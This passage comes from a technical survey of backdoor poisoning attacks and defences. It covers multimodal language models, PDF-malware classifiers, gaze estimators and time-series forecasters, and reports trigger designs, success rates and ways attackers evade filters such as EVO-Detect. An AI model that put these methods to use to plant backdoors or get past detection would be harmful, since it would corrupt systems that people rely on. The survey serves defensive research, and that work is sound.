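*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two such models, using photographs. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, attacks that included a text trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time for most attack goals, while small image triggers were much weaker. When the goal was to make LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer, a trigger word worked every time, a pattern blended over the whole image worked 97.3% of the time, and a small patch never worked. If document models behave similarly, a defender who looks only for suspicious stamps on the page will miss the more effective triggers in the question.

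Rong, Huang and colleagues present Trap on Text, a method for checking individual inputs, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*. The method replaces every token of the question with a random one and leaves the image unchanged. As with STRIP, an answer that barely changes is suspicious, so the method looks for phrases that appear in the answers to both questions and for an unusually small change in the entropy of the output. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights or any clean examples.

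Rong and colleagues used ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, some with pictures. Many document systems instead send the same instruction with every page, such as "extract the total". A clean model fine-tuned on that one task may well extract the total even when the instruction is nonsense, and Trap on Text would then flag ordinary invoices.

*EVO-Detect*, from Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cues*, filters training data instead. It runs each training sample through the fine-tuned model and follows the first five tokens of the answer in two ways, which the researchers call dual-flow trajectory analysis. One part tracks how the model divides its attention between image and text. The other compares the model's predictions for the complete input with its predictions when it receives only the image or only the text. At each token t, the difference is

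gₜ = JS(full, image only) − JS(full, text only)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. If a visual trigger controls the answer, removing the text changes little, so the first term is close to zero and gₜ is strongly negative. A text trigger has the opposite effect. The detector compares these values with those of 64 clean samples, and with harmless but noisy samples so that it does not mistake ordinary noise for a backdoor.

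Huang and colleagues tested six attacks on two models and four datasets. Retraining on the filtered data cut the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 3.3%, while average performance on clean inputs fell only from 74.9% to 74.4%. TCAP, an older filter that relies on attention alone, left the success rate at 44.4%. The new filter had to follow several tokens to work well. In one set of tests with Qwen3-VL, its F1 score for finding poisoned samples was 19% to 25% with one token and 83% to 97% with five.

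An attacker can evade this defence by delaying the malicious text. When the backdoor needed a trigger in both the image and the text, a delay of seven tokens raised the attack's success rate after filtering to 43.3%. The defender can counter this by following twelve tokens instead of five, which lowered the rate to 3.3%. Checking each sample takes about four seconds, which is acceptable for a single pass over a training set.

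The four datasets contain science questions, questions about simple diagrams, and photographs with captions, and none is a document benchmark. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) also uses photographs, from COCO and Flickr30k. EVO-Detect might adapt better than Trap on Text to a system with a fixed instruction, because its clean samples can come from the same kind of page that the system reads and show how much the instruction normally matters.

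### Classifiers of malicious PDF files

A PDF-malware classifier decides whether a file is malicious from features such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects, rather than by reading the page. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) describes the file structure behind these features. A PDF file has a header with the version, a body of numbered objects, a table with the position of each object, and a trailer that specifies where a PDF reader should start. PDF readers open only the objects listed in the table, so a file can contain others that never appear on screen. If a classifier counts these unlisted objects, an attacker can use them as part of a trigger.

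The attacker cannot choose the trigger's features freely, because the file must still open and the malicious code must still run. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studied triggers under this restriction. Security companies often train on files submitted by outsiders and labelled by antivirus programs. The attacker cannot change those labels, so this clean-label attack poisons the training data with harmless files that carry the trigger.

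Severi and colleagues chose the trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's decision. One kind of trigger gives influential features rare values. Another copies a combination of values that already occurs in many harmless files, so the poisoned files resemble them.

They tested the blended kind on 10,000 PDF files with 135 features each. Their editing tool could reliably change only 30 of the features. After each edit they recomputed the features from the new file, in case the edit had changed others, such as the file size. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, the classifier recognised on average only 21% of the triggered malicious files. A clean classifier would have caught all of them.

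Severi and colleagues checked directly whether Windows programs still worked after being altered. Their general-purpose editing tool could change only 17 of the 2,351 features. All the harmless programs remained harmless, but only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered malware kept its malicious function.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the TrojAI programme used a similar attack for a model-level detection task. The classifiers were small neural networks with two to seven layers, trained on 9,000 harmless and 10,982 malicious PDF files. Each trigger set between 3 and 30 influential features to very common or very rare values. The organisers kept a poisoned sample only if its features still corresponded to a valid PDF file.

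Neural Cleanse is a poor fit for this task because its outlier test cannot work with only two classes. An unrestricted trigger search could also find combinations of features that no working file can have. In a similar TrojAI task with Android apps, the best existing method the organisers tried used the networks' gradients and had an AUC of 0.87, but only 0.62 for blended triggers, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

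Severi and colleagues tested three ways to filter the training data, mainly on Windows programs. After reducing the data to the 32 most important features, they tried a clustering method that finds dense groups, spectral signatures, and an isolation forest, which finds samples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The table shows the results for a classifier made of decision trees, with 6,000 poisoned files among 600,000.

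| Filter | Rare values: poisoned files removed | Rare values: triggered malware recognised | Blended: poisoned files removed | Blended: triggered malware recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.4% | – | 83.2% |
| Clustering | 3,825 | 74.2% | 1,607 | 84.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 71.2% | 328 | 79.3% |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 99.2% | 204 | 83.7% |

The isolation forest removed every file with rare values, but also about 11,000 harmless files. It found few of the blended files, although these did less damage here. Spectral signatures discarded about 45,000 harmless files in both cases.

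The reduction to 32 features was crucial. With all the features, the isolation forest found only about 1% of the poisoned Windows programs and 12.5% of the poisoned PDF files. The study gives no other filtering result for PDFs, although the blended trigger was far more damaging there than on Windows.

A defender could also rewrite each PDF file before computing its features, dropping every object that PDF readers ignore. This would remove a trigger hidden in those objects, but not one that depends on ordinary properties such as the number of pages.

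## How do you search for a trigger when the output is a number and not a class?

Document models differ from image classifiers in both input and output, so it is hard to tell which difference makes a detector fail. Image regression models differ only in the output, returning one or more numbers on a continuous scale instead of a class. A gaze estimator, for example, takes a photograph of a face and returns the horizontal and vertical angles of the person's gaze. Driver-monitoring systems use these angles to check whether the driver is watching the road.

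*SecureGaze* (Du, Jia and Liu, 2025) planted a backdoor in a gaze estimator by pasting white squares onto faces in the training photographs. The target was zero degrees for both gaze angles. Four volunteers then looked at the corners of a computer screen with a piece of white tape on their faces. The average distance between the estimates and the target ranged across volunteers from 1.0 to 1.7 degrees with the tape, and from 9.8 to 18.9 degrees without it. This average distance is called the *attack error* and replaces the attack success rate.

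### Why trying every output fails

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, but a gaze estimator has infinitely many possible outputs. A defender could divide the outputs into one-degree steps, which would give 60 × 60 = 3,600 targets if each of the two gaze angles covers 60 degrees. Searching all of them would take about 15 hours at the speed Neural Cleanse reached on its largest face-recognition network. Head-pose estimators return three angles, so the same range and step size would give 216,000 targets, which would take about five weeks to search.

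The other problem is that neighbouring targets have similar triggers, which a faster computer would not solve. A patch that makes the model report 10 degrees is almost as good a trigger for 11 degrees. In a backdoored model, the mask sizes would therefore fall gradually towards the attacker's target and rise again on the other side. A clean model's mask sizes probably vary gradually too, since the image should need less change to produce a direction close to the average gaze than an extreme one. Neural Cleanse's outlier test needs distinct classes, one of which stands out, so it does not suit mask sizes that vary gradually across a continuous range of targets.

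Ten-degree steps would reduce the work to 36 searches, but the true trigger could then send outputs to a point 7 degrees from the nearest target tested. The search might reject that trigger or enlarge it until it no longer looked suspicious. The defender could accept any output within the ten-degree bin, but many clean photographs already fall in or near it, so a small alteration might be enough to move outputs into the bin even in a clean model.

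Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, tried a simpler adaptation of Neural Cleanse in which the optimiser chooses the target along with the mask and the pattern. This takes one search per model, but it also yields only one mask, so the defender has to compare it with masks from other models. The paper also adapted FeatureRE, the method from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, in the same way. FeatureRE looks for a few internal neurons whose activations fall in a narrow range when the trigger is present.

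Neither adaptation worked reliably. On gaze estimators with four kinds of backdoor, the adapted Neural Cleanse had AUCs between 0.005 and 0.94. An AUC of 0.005 means the clean models almost always needed a smaller alteration than the backdoored ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. One possible reason is that, with a free target, the optimiser can reach a moderate loss by setting the target to the average gaze direction and leaving the pictures nearly unchanged.

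### Searching for outputs that agree

Du and colleagues present their method, DRMGuard, as the first defence to identify backdoored deep regression models in the image domain. A trigger with a fixed target makes the model give nearly the same output for every image. DRMGuard therefore looks for a small change to the images that makes the outputs nearly the same, without searching for a particular target value.

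A small generator network turns each clean picture x into an altered picture x′. The alteration can differ from picture to picture, so the method also covers triggers without a fixed pattern. For a model with d output numbers, the defender trains the generator to minimise

(λ₁ / d) · Σⱼ Var(fⱼ(x′)) + average of ‖x′ − x‖₁ + λ₂ · r

The first term is the variance of each output number over the altered pictures, averaged over the d numbers. Suppose three people look 20 degrees to the left, straight ahead and 20 degrees to the right. The variance of these angles, −20, 0 and 20, is 267. If an alteration changes the model's estimates to 9, 10 and 11, the variance falls to 0.67. The middle term adds up the changes to all the pixels, which keeps the alteration small.

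The last term, r, concerns the model's internal features. The final layer of a regression network computes each output from the feature list h and a list of weights wⱼ:

outputⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ ‖h‖ cos αⱼ + bⱼ

Here αⱼ is the angle between h and wⱼ. The weights and the constant bⱼ are the same for every picture, so the output depends only on the length of h and the angle, even in models that apply one more fixed function to the result. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a few strongly activated neurons can decide the result. In a regression model every neuron contributes to the number, which is why Du and colleagues measured the whole feature list.

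They compared the variance of the angles on triggered pictures with the variance on clean ones. Across four attacks and two datasets, this ratio was between 0.0002 and 0.08. The same ratio for the length of h was less consistent and reached 2.57 in one model. When the angle is close to 90 degrees its cosine is close to zero, so the length hardly affects the output. DRMGuard therefore uses only the angles:

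r = (1 / d) · Σⱼ Var(αⱼ on altered pictures) / Var(αⱼ on clean pictures)

Unaltered pictures have an r of exactly 1, so the generator cannot keep this term low by leaving the pictures unchanged. Without the term, the search made only tiny changes that did not bring the outputs close together, and DRMGuard reported a backdoor in all ten clean models tested.

The generator had another shortcut, which was to smudge the eyes. A gaze estimator that cannot see the eyes gives similar answers for everyone, with or without a backdoor. Du and colleagues therefore calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, scale this to a value T between 0 and 1, and mix the original picture back in:

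x′ = (1 − T) · G(x) + T · x

G(x) is the image the generator produces. Where T is high, as around the eyes, most of the original image remains, so the search also has to cover other regions. Without this step, DRMGuard again flagged all ten clean models.

Finally, the defender averages the total pixel change over the clean pictures. DRMGuard reports a backdoor if this average is below 3% of the largest sum of pixel values in any clean picture. According to the group's later paper, the 3% is the mean for ten clean gaze models minus two standard deviations. The defender therefore needs some clean reference models for the task, or has to trust a threshold that someone else derived from such models.

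### How well it separates the models

Du and colleagues tested gaze estimation and head-pose estimation, with two datasets for each. The defender had the trained model and a clean 10% of the dataset. The table gives the results for WaNet, an attack that uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger.

| Dataset | Task | Backdoored models found (of 10) | Clean models flagged (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
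| MPIIFaceGaze | Gaze | 10 | 1 |
| ColumbiaGaze | Gaze | 8 | 4 |
| Biwi Kinect | Head pose | 10 | 0 |
| Pandora | Head pose | 7 | 0 |

They also tried three other attacks on MPIIFaceGaze, again with ten backdoored models each. DRMGuard detected all the backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean model in ten. The next table compares the AUCs of the three detection methods on this dataset.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse, adapted | FeatureRE, adapted | DRMGuard |
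|---|---|---|---|
| Red square (BadNets) | 0.270 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
| Red square on pictures already close to the target (Clean Label) | 0.005 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| Different pattern for each picture (input-aware attack) | 0.300 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.940 | 0.560 | 1.000 |

DRMGuard's AUCs were perfect, so the false alarm on MPIIFaceGaze came from where the threshold was set. The weights matter too, since lowering λ₂ from 800 to 600 raised the false alarms from one in ten clean models to five in ten. A defender with a new task would have to find suitable settings without knowing which models are backdoored.

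In *SecureGaze*, Du and colleagues tested essentially the same method on more models. On MPIIFaceGaze, it found all 100 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 20 clean ones. On GazeCapture, a dataset of smartphone photographs from more than 1,450 people, it found 99 of 100 and wrongly flagged 2 of 20. With a separate threshold of 5% for head pose, it made no mistakes on 40 Pandora models, whereas DRMGuard had missed three in ten backdoored models there. Each search took about 12 minutes. The researchers warn that a fixed threshold may fail if the attacker uses a large trigger, because imitating it would also take a large alteration.

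The other two classifier defences that the group adapted, fine-pruning and ANP, repair a model. ANP deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. DRMGuard repairs a model by fine-tuning it on correctly labelled pictures, some clean and some with the reconstructed trigger. The table gives average errors in degrees on triggered pictures for one gaze model with a WaNet backdoor. A good repair brings the estimates close to the true gaze and far from the target.

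| Repair | Distance from the attacker's target | Distance from the true gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.7 | 16.8 |
| ANP | 4.9 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning on clean pictures only | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| DRMGuard | 15.4 | 3.3 |

Both pruning methods left the estimates badly wrong, which fits the argument that no small group of neurons carries the backdoor. But plain fine-tuning did nearly as well as DRMGuard, so most of the repair did not require reconstructing the trigger.

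### Targets that move with the input

DRMGuard's variance and angle terms depend on the attacker wanting one constant output, while its limit on pixel changes does not. Du and colleagues tested an attacker who keeps a constant target but trains the model to hide the regularity in the angles. With a strong penalty for that regularity, detection accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.5%, while the attack error rose from 1.5 to 10.8 degrees. They consider such an attack ineffective, but the triggered estimates were still 12.8 degrees from the true gaze on average, which is enough for an attacker who only wants a driver monitor to be wrong.

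An attacker can also use a target that is not constant. The table uses the same three people as before, whose true angles are −20, 0 and 20 degrees.

| Attacker's target | Triggered outputs | Variance | Share of the clean variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 degrees | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the true angle | −10, 0, 10 | 67 | 0.25 |
| True angle plus 10 degrees | −10, 10, 30 | 267 | 1 |
| Double the true angle | −40, 0, 40 | 1,067 | 4 |

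Adding a constant to the outputs leaves their variance unchanged, and multiplying them by k multiplies it by k². A search for low variance therefore does not favor a trigger that shifts or doubles the output.

Targets that vary with the input are common in regression. In a linear model, a fixed patch adds the same amount to every prediction. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) explains that an attacker who wants one particular value has to tune the patch's strength to each input. In *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the target is a fraction or a multiple of the true number of people. With a rain pattern as the trigger and a target of one fifth, one model reported 24% of the true count on average. Du and colleagues cite this attack as an example of a fixed target, although the model's output still rises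 and falls with the size of the crowd.

In *6DAttack*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that estimate an object's position and rotation. When a second object, the trigger, is in view, the model adds the attacker's offset to the correct answer. Fine-tuning on clean data changed the direction of the offset but did not remove it. In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose as the target output a map of distances in which only the car carrying the trigger disappears. They decided against using the same map for every scene because it would be unrealistic and easy to detect.

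Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the SecureGaze detector against targets of this kind in *Follow My Eyes*. Their models take a picture and a request such as "find the fork" and predict the sequence of points where a person would look. One backdoor made the model search for a knife instead. Another kept the right object but added two extra stops, which made the predicted search about 200 to 260 milliseconds longer when 10% of the training data was poisoned. Both outputs depend on the scene. The researchers had also tried a fixed path, but its two points formed obvious clusters in a plot of the training data, so an attacker has a reason to vary the target even if nobody inspects the finished model.

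Their version of the detector limits the size of the alteration and flags a model if the angle ratio falls below 0.1. It missed all the backdoored models, whose ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.25. The clean model's ratio was 0.166, within that range, so no other threshold would have separated it from the backdoored models. When Romero and colleagues allowed a somewhat larger alteration, the clean model's ratio fell to 0.073, which would have been a false alarm.

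They give two reasons for the failure: the outputs do not converge on one value, and the detector has to search pictures and text together. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two factors. Running the same detector on a model with a fixed path would help. If it failed there too, the varied targets could not be the only cause.

A defender could look for a backdoor that adds a constant shift by minimising the variance of f(x′) − f(x) instead of f(x′). An unaltered picture would also satisfy this, with a shift of zero, so the defender would need to require a minimum shift. If the backdoor multiplies the output by a constant, the defender could use the ratio of the two outputs instead. But each version assumes a particular relation between the true answer and the target, and neither fits a backdoor that redirects a search from a fork to a knife.

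An older defence searches for inputs that produce wrong outputs, so it needs no assumption about how the target varies. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (Li, Kesidis and colleagues, 2021) studied a network that estimates the price of a financial option from five numbers. The trigger was a particular range of market conditions, and the target output was 1.5 times the correct price. The defender could calculate the correct price for any input with a slower method, and used gradients to find the inputs where the network's error was largest.

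A large error is suspicious where there are many training samples, because the network should be accurate there. Of 15,847 points with large errors, only the six in or near the backdoor's range had more than 500 training samples close by. The attacker had made detection easier by adding 10,000 samples, most of them correctly labelled, to that small region to confine the backdoor to it. The method also requires a way to calculate the right answer for any input the search tries, and no formula gives the true gaze direction for an altered photograph of a face.

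## What happens when image defences are applied to time-series forecasting?

A time-series forecaster predicts future values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, from past ones. As with gaze estimators, its outputs are numbers, so a defender has no list of classes to try. Forecasting adds two difficulties. Most forecasters read several variables recorded together, called *channels*, and an attacker may alter only a few of them. The training samples also overlap. Each sample, called a *window*, is a stretch of past values and the future values the model must predict. The next window starts one step later, so it contains almost the same numbers.

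### A pattern written into the future

In 2024, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, extended backdoor attacks from classifying time series to forecasting them. Their attacker alters the training series itself. At a chosen moment, BackTime overwrites the last four values of some channels with a trigger and the next seven values with a target pattern. Both consist of offsets from the last normal reading. In an invented example, a road sensor counted 200 vehicles just before the trigger:

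| | Trigger (4 steps) | Target pattern (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | +5, −8, +6, −3 | 0, +10, +20, +30, +20, +10, 0 |
| Value written | 205, 192, 206, 197 | 200, 210, 220, 230, 220, 210, 200 |

After training, the model forecasts a peak whenever the input contains such a wobble. The height of the peak depends on the last normal reading. If a sensor's last normal reading was 50 vehicles, for example, the model forecasts a peak of 80. DRMGuard would therefore be a poor fit, because it searches for inputs that all lead to the same output.

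BackTime uses a small neural network to compute a different trigger for each moment, taking into account which channels rise and fall together. It caps the size of the offsets and pushes their sum towards zero, so the trigger looks like ordinary noise. The network uses only earlier values, because an attacker who manipulates a live sensor feed cannot wait to see the true reading. Lin and colleagues found that a backdoor is easiest to plant at moments when a clean model forecasts badly, so BackTime poisons those first.

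In BackTime, the attacker by default poisons 3% of the time steps and 30% of the channels. On PEMS03, which contains readings from 358 traffic sensors, clean models' forecasts were on average 35.6 away from the target pattern. With BackTime's trigger, the backdoored models' forecasts were 17.5 away, about as close as their forecasts on clean inputs were to the real values (18.2). The clean models' error on clean inputs was 17.3. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65 for detecting the altered stretches in five datasets.

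BackTime's forecasts cover only 12 steps. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to 720. The attacker is a contractor who trains the model, and so can change the training procedure as well as the data. BadTime splits the trigger between the channels that most influence the target channel. It times each piece to match the delay at which its channel best predicts the target. A change in temperature, for example, may affect electricity demand only hours later. The training procedure gives the few poisoned values a separate loss term, because they would otherwise contribute little to the loss among hundreds of normal values.

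In 720-step forecasts of hourly data from an electricity transformer, the average error against the attacker's target was 0.96 for a clean model, 0.86 for a model backdoored with BackTime and 0.51 for one backdoored with BadTime. The target pattern filled the first 396 steps of the forecast.

### Thirteen defences, adapted

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, ICML 2026) adapted 13 defences to forecasting and tested them on the same models. The datasets were PEMS03; a weather dataset with 21 channels; and ETTm1, which records the load and oil temperature of an electricity transformer in seven channels. The forecasters were two transformers, FEDformer and SimpleTM, and a convolutional network, TimesNet. Each read 12 past steps and predicted the next 12.

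The main attacks were BackTime, a fixed random trigger ("Random") and FreqBack-TSF, which optimises one trigger for all poisoned moments. The poisoning rates were BackTime's 3% and 30%. Nguyen and colleagues changed as little as possible in each defence:

| Defence | How it normally works | What changed for forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Removes samples whose features are outliers within their class | Automatically formed clusters replace the classes |
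| TED | Tracks how a sample's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer | The same clusters replace the classes |
| TED++ | Does the same, with a penalty for features far from the rest of their class | The same clusters replace the classes |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further on clean data | Uses a forecasting loss and 5% of the training windows, known to be clean |
| Fine-pruning | Deletes neurons that are dormant on clean data, then fine-tunes | Stops pruning when the forecasting error has risen by a set amount |
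| NAD | Fine-tunes a copy, then trains the suspect model to match the copy's internal attention maps | Uses the same 5% of clean windows |
| IMS | Learns what to prune with the help of synthesised disturbances | Measures whether two forecasts agree by their squared difference |
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | Isolates the samples learned fastest, then unlearns them | Uses a forecasting loss |
| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor that overrides the attacker's | The harmless trigger adds a small constant to the forecast, which the defender subtracts again |
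| ESTI | Splits the data by loss and trains a separate "trap" on the suspicious part | Uses the forecasting loss of each window |
| STRIP | Blends the input with clean ones and looks for unusually certain outputs | The variance of the forecasts replaces entropy |
| TeCo | Corrupts the input in several ways and compares the effects | Adds noise, blanks out late values, shuffles or smooths, and measures how far the forecast moves |
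| IBD-PSC | Rescales part of the model and flags inputs whose output stays the same | Measures how far the forecast moves |

The test covered a range of settings for several methods. PDB had an unrealistic advantage, because its set-up assumes that the defender knows the length of the attacker's trigger. Neural Cleanse was not included, because it needs a class for every search. IMS is the only method tested that synthesises anything like a trigger, so the results are weak evidence about trigger inversion in general. A European Space Agency competition examines trigger inversion more directly.

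### Scoring a defended forecaster

Nguyen and colleagues measure two average errors. C, the error on clean inputs, is the distance between the forecast and the actual future values, and should stay low. P, the error against the attacker's target, corresponds to the attack error for gaze estimators and should become high.

P also rises if a defence simply ruins the forecaster. The Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating, or FDER, therefore combines the two:

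FDER = ½ · [1 + max(0, 1 − P₀/P) − max(0, 1 − C₀/C)]

C₀ and P₀ are the errors of the backdoored model before the defence. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. On PEMS03 under BackTime, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, TimeGuard, raised P from 14.201 to 39.303 and C from 17.607 to 18.048. These are averages over the three forecasters, and they give

1 − 14.201/39.303 = 0.639

1 − 17.607/18.048 = 0.024

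FDER = ½ · (1 + 0.639 − 0.024) = 0.807

The published score is 0.808, because the paper computes it for each forecaster separately and then averages.

The rating penalises damage to normal forecasts only lightly. A defence that triples P but also doubles C scores 0.58, which counts as an improvement even though the error on normal forecasts has doubled. The rating also does not measure whether the forecast for a triggered input is correct, only whether it is far from what the attacker wanted.

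### Most of the defences did almost nothing

The table shows results for the ten defences that act on the training data or the model. The two error columns are for BackTime on PEMS03.

| Defence | Needs clean data | Clean error | Error against the target | FDER, BackTime | FDER, Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 14.2 | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | No | 18.7 | 15.2 | 0.539 | 0.502 |
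| TED | Yes | 18.6 | 14.0 | 0.495 | 0.528 |
| TED++ | Yes | 18.6 | 14.5 | 0.513 | 0.499 |
| IMS | Yes | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.509 | 0.466 |
| ABL | No | 18.8 | 14.5 | 0.509 | 0.493 |
| ESTI | Yes | 19.2 | 15.9 | 0.532 | 0.454 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 18.9 | 18.2 | 0.594 | 0.625 |
| NAD | Yes | 18.6 | 18.2 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| PDB | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.639 | 0.693 |

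The methods that filter samples, synthesise disturbances or rely on the training loss all stayed near 0.5. Only the last four helped, and all four need data known to be clean. Such data is hard to get for time series because nobody can check a traffic curve for tampering by looking at it.

Results differed widely between forecasters, which the averages do not show. Against the random trigger, fine-tuning scored 0.832 on FEDformer and 0.441 on TimesNet. On TimesNet, it barely moved the forecasts away from the attacker's target, while the error on clean data rose from 19.1 to 22.9.

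Xiang and colleagues measured how much clean data such repairs need. Their removal rate is 0% if the backdoor is intact and 100% if the repaired model's forecasts are as far from the attacker's target as a clean model's. The table shows this rate for TimesNet models with a BadTime backdoor when the defender has 5% or 50% of the training data. ETTh1 is the hourly electricity-transformer dataset.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning, 5% | Fine-tuning, 50% | Fine-pruning, 5% | Fine-pruning, 50% |
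|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 52.0% | 88.8% | 67.9% | 96.3% |
| ETTm1 | 18.0% | 85.7% | 53.5% | 98.2% |
| Weather | 19.5% | 94.5% | 20.5% | 62.0% |

Pruning alone removed between 12% and 34%, even though it deleted 90% of the channels in one of the network's late layers. BadTime starts from real segments of the data when it builds its trigger, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that the trigger therefore uses neurons that are also active on clean inputs. A customer who has to retrain on half the data loses much of the benefit of hiring a contractor. The clean error stayed close to a clean model's in every case, so the customer can't use it to tell whether the repair worked.

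The three input-level detectors did little better than guessing. TeCo did best, with an average AUC of 0.551 over the three datasets and two attacks. STRIP took 198 to 278 seconds to process 200 inputs that the forecaster alone handled in about 2.4 seconds.

Some of the AUCs were far below 0.5. On a SimpleTM weather model with a random trigger, IBD-PSC had an AUC of 0.047, so it almost always ranked clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing the score would have raised the AUC to 0.953. But on a TimesNet model with the same data and attack, the AUC was 0.573, so a defender would have to know in advance whether to reverse the score.

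### A few channels among many

Nguyen and colleagues give two causes for these failures. The first is that most defences evaluate each window as a whole, while the attacker alters only some of its channels.

Suppose a filter scores how unusual each channel looks, and gives ordinary channels a 2 and poisoned ones a 10. On PEMS03 the attacker poisons about 107 of the 358 channels, so the average for a poisoned window is

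(107 × 10 + 251 × 2) / 358 = 4.4

A snowstorm that raises every channel to 5 would look more suspicious. Averaging over many channels would smooth out such disturbances if the channels varied independently, but roads in the same network get busy at the same time. A search that synthesises a trigger has a similar problem, because it adjusts all the channels at once and spreads the trigger over channels unrelated to the backdoor.

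The best evidence for this explanation comes from TimeGuard, which evaluates each channel separately. When Nguyen and colleagues made it evaluate whole windows instead, its FDER on PEMS03 fell from 0.808 to 0.507 under BackTime and from 0.868 to 0.478 under the random trigger.

Dilution may not be the only reason that the sample filters failed. Spectral signatures compares samples within a class, and the clusters used in place of classes here may not group the poisoned windows together. STRIP relies on a trigger forcing the same output on every blend, but BackTime's target depends on the last normal reading, which changes when the defender mixes in another window. Running the filters on data with every channel poisoned would remove dilution and show whether they still fail without it. The paper reports results in that setting only for PDB and TimeGuard.

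### When poisoned windows are no easier to learn

The second cause affects ABL and ESTI, which rely on the loss falling faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. When Nguyen and colleagues tracked the loss of a FEDformer model on poisoned weather data, the losses of the two groups became almost indistinguishable within the first few passes.

They give two likely reasons. A classifier can learn a trigger as a simple shortcut to one class, but a forecaster must produce a whole curve of exact values for every window, poisoned or not. The windows also overlap. With 12 past and 12 future steps, the 11 values that BackTime writes at one moment appear in 34 different windows:

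| Position of the altered values | Windows | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the future part | 12 | To predict a trigger or pattern without any warning |
| Trigger partly in the past, partly in the future | 3 | To complete a trigger it has only begun to see |
| Whole trigger in the past, at least some of the pattern in the future | 7 | The backdoor |
| Only in the past part | 12 | To predict normal values from an altered past |

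The model learns the backdoor only from the third group, and only one of that group's seven windows contains the trigger right at the end of the past and the complete pattern after it. The first group is hard to learn, so its loss stays high, and a filter that flags low-loss windows will miss many of the windows with altered values.

The overlap also means that deleting every affected window removes a lot of clean data. If the attacker poisons 3% of the moments and spaces them evenly, there is one every 33 steps, and virtually every window contains an altered value. BackTime's poisoned moments probably cluster in periods that are hard to forecast, so the real share of affected windows should be lower, but a defender who discards them all would still lose far more than 3% of the data.

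### Training only on trusted channels

TimeGuard leaves the windows in place and decides, for each channel of each window, whether the model should learn from it. The decision is a mask, m, which is 1 for trusted entries and 0 for the rest. The training loss is the average over trusted entries only:

loss = Σ m · (forecasting error for that window and channel) / Σ m

The model still receives the complete past of every window, including any triggers. But it is not trained to reproduce target patterns that the mask excludes, so training does not reward it for linking the triggers to those patterns. In a window with 107 poisoned channels, it can keep learning from the other 251.

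The defender needs no clean data to choose the first trusted entries. Two filters each select 20% of the windows in every channel, and TimeGuard starts with those that pass both. If the filters were unrelated, about 4% of the windows in each channel would pass both.

The first filter uses *backcasting*, which means predicting the past from the future. The defender trains a second model for ten passes on time-reversed windows and keeps the entries it reconstructs best. An attacker designs the trigger to predict the pattern that follows, but the trigger may not be predictable from that pattern. BackTime's triggers vary from moment to moment, so the second model cannot reconstruct them exactly from the pattern alone. A fixed trigger should be easier to reconstruct because it is the same each time.

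The second filter removes near-copies. Poisoned windows in one channel contain similar triggers followed by the same pattern, so each has many close neighbours. TimeGuard measures the correlation r between two windows, takes 1 − r as their distance and averages this over the 20 or 32 nearest neighbours. It keeps the entries with the largest averages. The correlation gives most weight to the steps around the boundary between past and future, where BackTime writes its values. A value two steps from the centre of the weighting gets 61% of the central weight, and a value six steps away gets 1%.

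Nguyen and colleagues support this filter with a theorem. They approximate the forecaster by a weighted average: to predict what follows a triggered input, it averages the futures of all training windows and gives more weight to those with a similar past. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary windows with a weight of 0.001 each and 30 poisoned ones with a weight of 0.8. The poisoned windows then have a combined weight of 24 against 1, and the forecast is 96% the attacker's. If the poisoned pasts resemble the triggered input much less and have a weight of only 0.01 each, their share falls to 23%. The theorem puts an upper limit on the attack's error:

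error against the target ≤ N_o · M · ε / (N_p · exp(−γσ²)) + L · σ

N_o and N_p are the numbers of ordinary and poisoned windows, and σ is the typical distance between the poisoned pasts and the triggered input. The constant ε is the weight of the most similar ordinary window, and M is the largest distance between an ordinary future and the target. γ sets how fast the weights shrink with distance, and L sets how fast the target changes with the input. A small σ makes both terms small, so a tight cluster of poisoned windows is enough for a successful attack. The paper concludes that successful attacks tend to form such clusters, but this does not follow from an upper limit, because a looser cluster might work as well.

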